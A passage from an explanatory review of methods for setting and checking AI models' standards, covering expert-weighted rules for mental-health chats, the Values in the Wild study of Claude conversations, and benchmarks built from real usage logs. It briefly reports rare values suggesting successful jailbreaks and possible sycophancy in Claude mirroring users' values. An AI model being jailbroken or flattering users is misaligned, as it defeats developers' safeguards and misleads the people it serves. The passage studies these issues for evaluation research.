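One objective for high-risk conversations was that "the user avoids impulsive actions". Under a matching rule, the model should avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as "You should just break up with your partner." This rule would apply if someone asked only whether their partner was manipulative, but not if they asked whether to leave.

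The score for an answer is a weighted average:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_r w_r\,a_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Here a is how well the answer follows rule r, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The weight w is the share of experts who thought the rule would help an objective minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. If an answer follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks another with a weight of 0.2, its score is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.5.

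Between 96% and 98% of voters supported each set of objectives, and support was at least 92% in every demographic group. Mental health experts rated 65 answers directly against the objectives, and the method's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.84. When the experts rated one answer positively and another negatively, the method would score the positive one higher about 96% of the time. Giving every rule the same weight lowered the correlation only to 0.83, so the experts' judgments about individual rules made little difference to the scores.

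This is good evidence that a model can apply such rules much as experts would, although 65 answers is a small test. The near-unanimous vote is less impressive, because few people would oppose an objective such as giving the user a better understanding of a diagnosis. An earlier process that asked the public to approve a whole policy on mental health got 76% support, and Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily on aims than on policies. If so, their method moves many of the disputed choices to the experts. The participants were also unusually keen on AI, with 29% more excited than concerned about it, compared with 10% in a national survey. Nobody followed real users to see whether the rules made them less impulsive.

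The study also suggests a better way to question experts. When experts first saw a rule, their personal support for it was slightly negatively correlated with how well it predicted good answers (−0.17). Their ratings of the rule's importance, given after they had considered how it would affect each objective, were positively correlated with how well it predicted good answers (0.29). Both correlations are weak, but developers can easily ask experts what a rule would achieve before asking whether they like it.

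### Comparing a model's values with the intended ones

A developer can also use logs to see which standards a trained model follows. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer required interpretation as well as facts. Claude then listed the values that seemed to guide each answer, such as "patient autonomy". The researchers clustered the resulting 3,307 distinct values into a taxonomy with five broad categories: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal.

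Huang and colleagues found that many of the values fitted Anthropic's original aims for Claude to be helpful ("accessibility"), harmless ("child safety") and honest ("historical accuracy"). They take this as a sign that Claude generally behaves as intended, but it is a fairly weak sign because those three aims are broad enough to cover almost any respectable value. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own answers.

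The outliers were more informative. A few values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", clearly conflicted with the aims. Most of these appeared in about 0.01% of the conversations, or roughly 30 of the 308,210. They were concentrated in particular tasks and suggested possible jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its training. The researchers passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams. An expert could have predicted that people would attempt jailbreaks, but the researchers used the log to find where they might be succeeding.

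Other results are hard to judge without a further standard. Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice. This emphasis might be what the person with the manipulative partner needs, or it might impose a therapist's idea of a good relationship on someone who doesn't share it. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user about 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was appropriate or sycophantic.

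### Tests built from real conversations

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, can also combine logs with written criteria. *K-Bench* (2026) traces this approach to WildBench, a 2024 benchmark of 1,024 difficult tasks selected from more than a million logged conversations. Each task has its own checklist. HealthBench has criteria from physicians, but most of its conversations are artificial.

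*Prosa* (2026) selected 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese and had GPT-5.2 write a checklist for each, producing 12,920 pass-or-fail criteria, or about 13 per conversation. This is far cheaper than hiring experts, but GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing answers from three strong models, including itself. If all three missed the same warning sign, the checklist could easily miss it too.

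*PRBench* (2025) relies much more on people. Its 25 topics in finance and law started from real usage data, but 182 experts refined them and wrote the users' messages and 19,356 criteria. Other experts then checked the rubrics. The criteria probably reflect professional standards better than criteria written by a model would, but the messages may be clearer than a worried client's.

*UXBench* (2026) uses more than 70,000 conversations from users of a Chinese AI assistant who agreed to share them. Its test cases include signals of how those users reacted, which help developers find answers that people disliked. But a developer who defined a good answer by those reactions could repeat OpenAI's mistake.

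The projects differ in where they got their topics, who set the standard and how they checked the results:

| Project | Topics | Standard | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's guidance study | Usage log, sorted into nine fixed domains | Anthropic's constitution | Claude, with a small sample checked by hand |
| OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations | The company's list of harms, plus usage data and user research | The company's guides, reviewed by experts | Automated tests and clinicians' ratings |
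| Konya and colleagues | Experts | Objectives from the public, rules from experts | GPT-4o, compared with experts |
| Huang and colleagues | Usage log | "Helpful, honest, harmless" | Claude's labels, with a sample checked by hand |
| *Prosa* | Usage log | GPT-5.2 | Pass-or-fail criteria |
| *PRBench* | Usage data, then experts | Experts | Rubrics, reviewed by other experts |
| *UXBench* | Usage log | Users' feedback | Models and experts verify the test cases |

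Requiring automatic checks can change which topics a test covers. *K-Bench* describes RealClawBench, which tests AI agents on 281 tasks from real sessions with software developers. A program scores each result, so the researchers could include only tasks that a program could verify. *K-Bench* itself, which covers scientific work, keeps the original requests and has judges score the results. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether an answer helped someone understand their relationship. A developer who insisted on automatic checks would therefore drop the request about the manipulative partner, even if it ranked near the top of the list drawn from the log.
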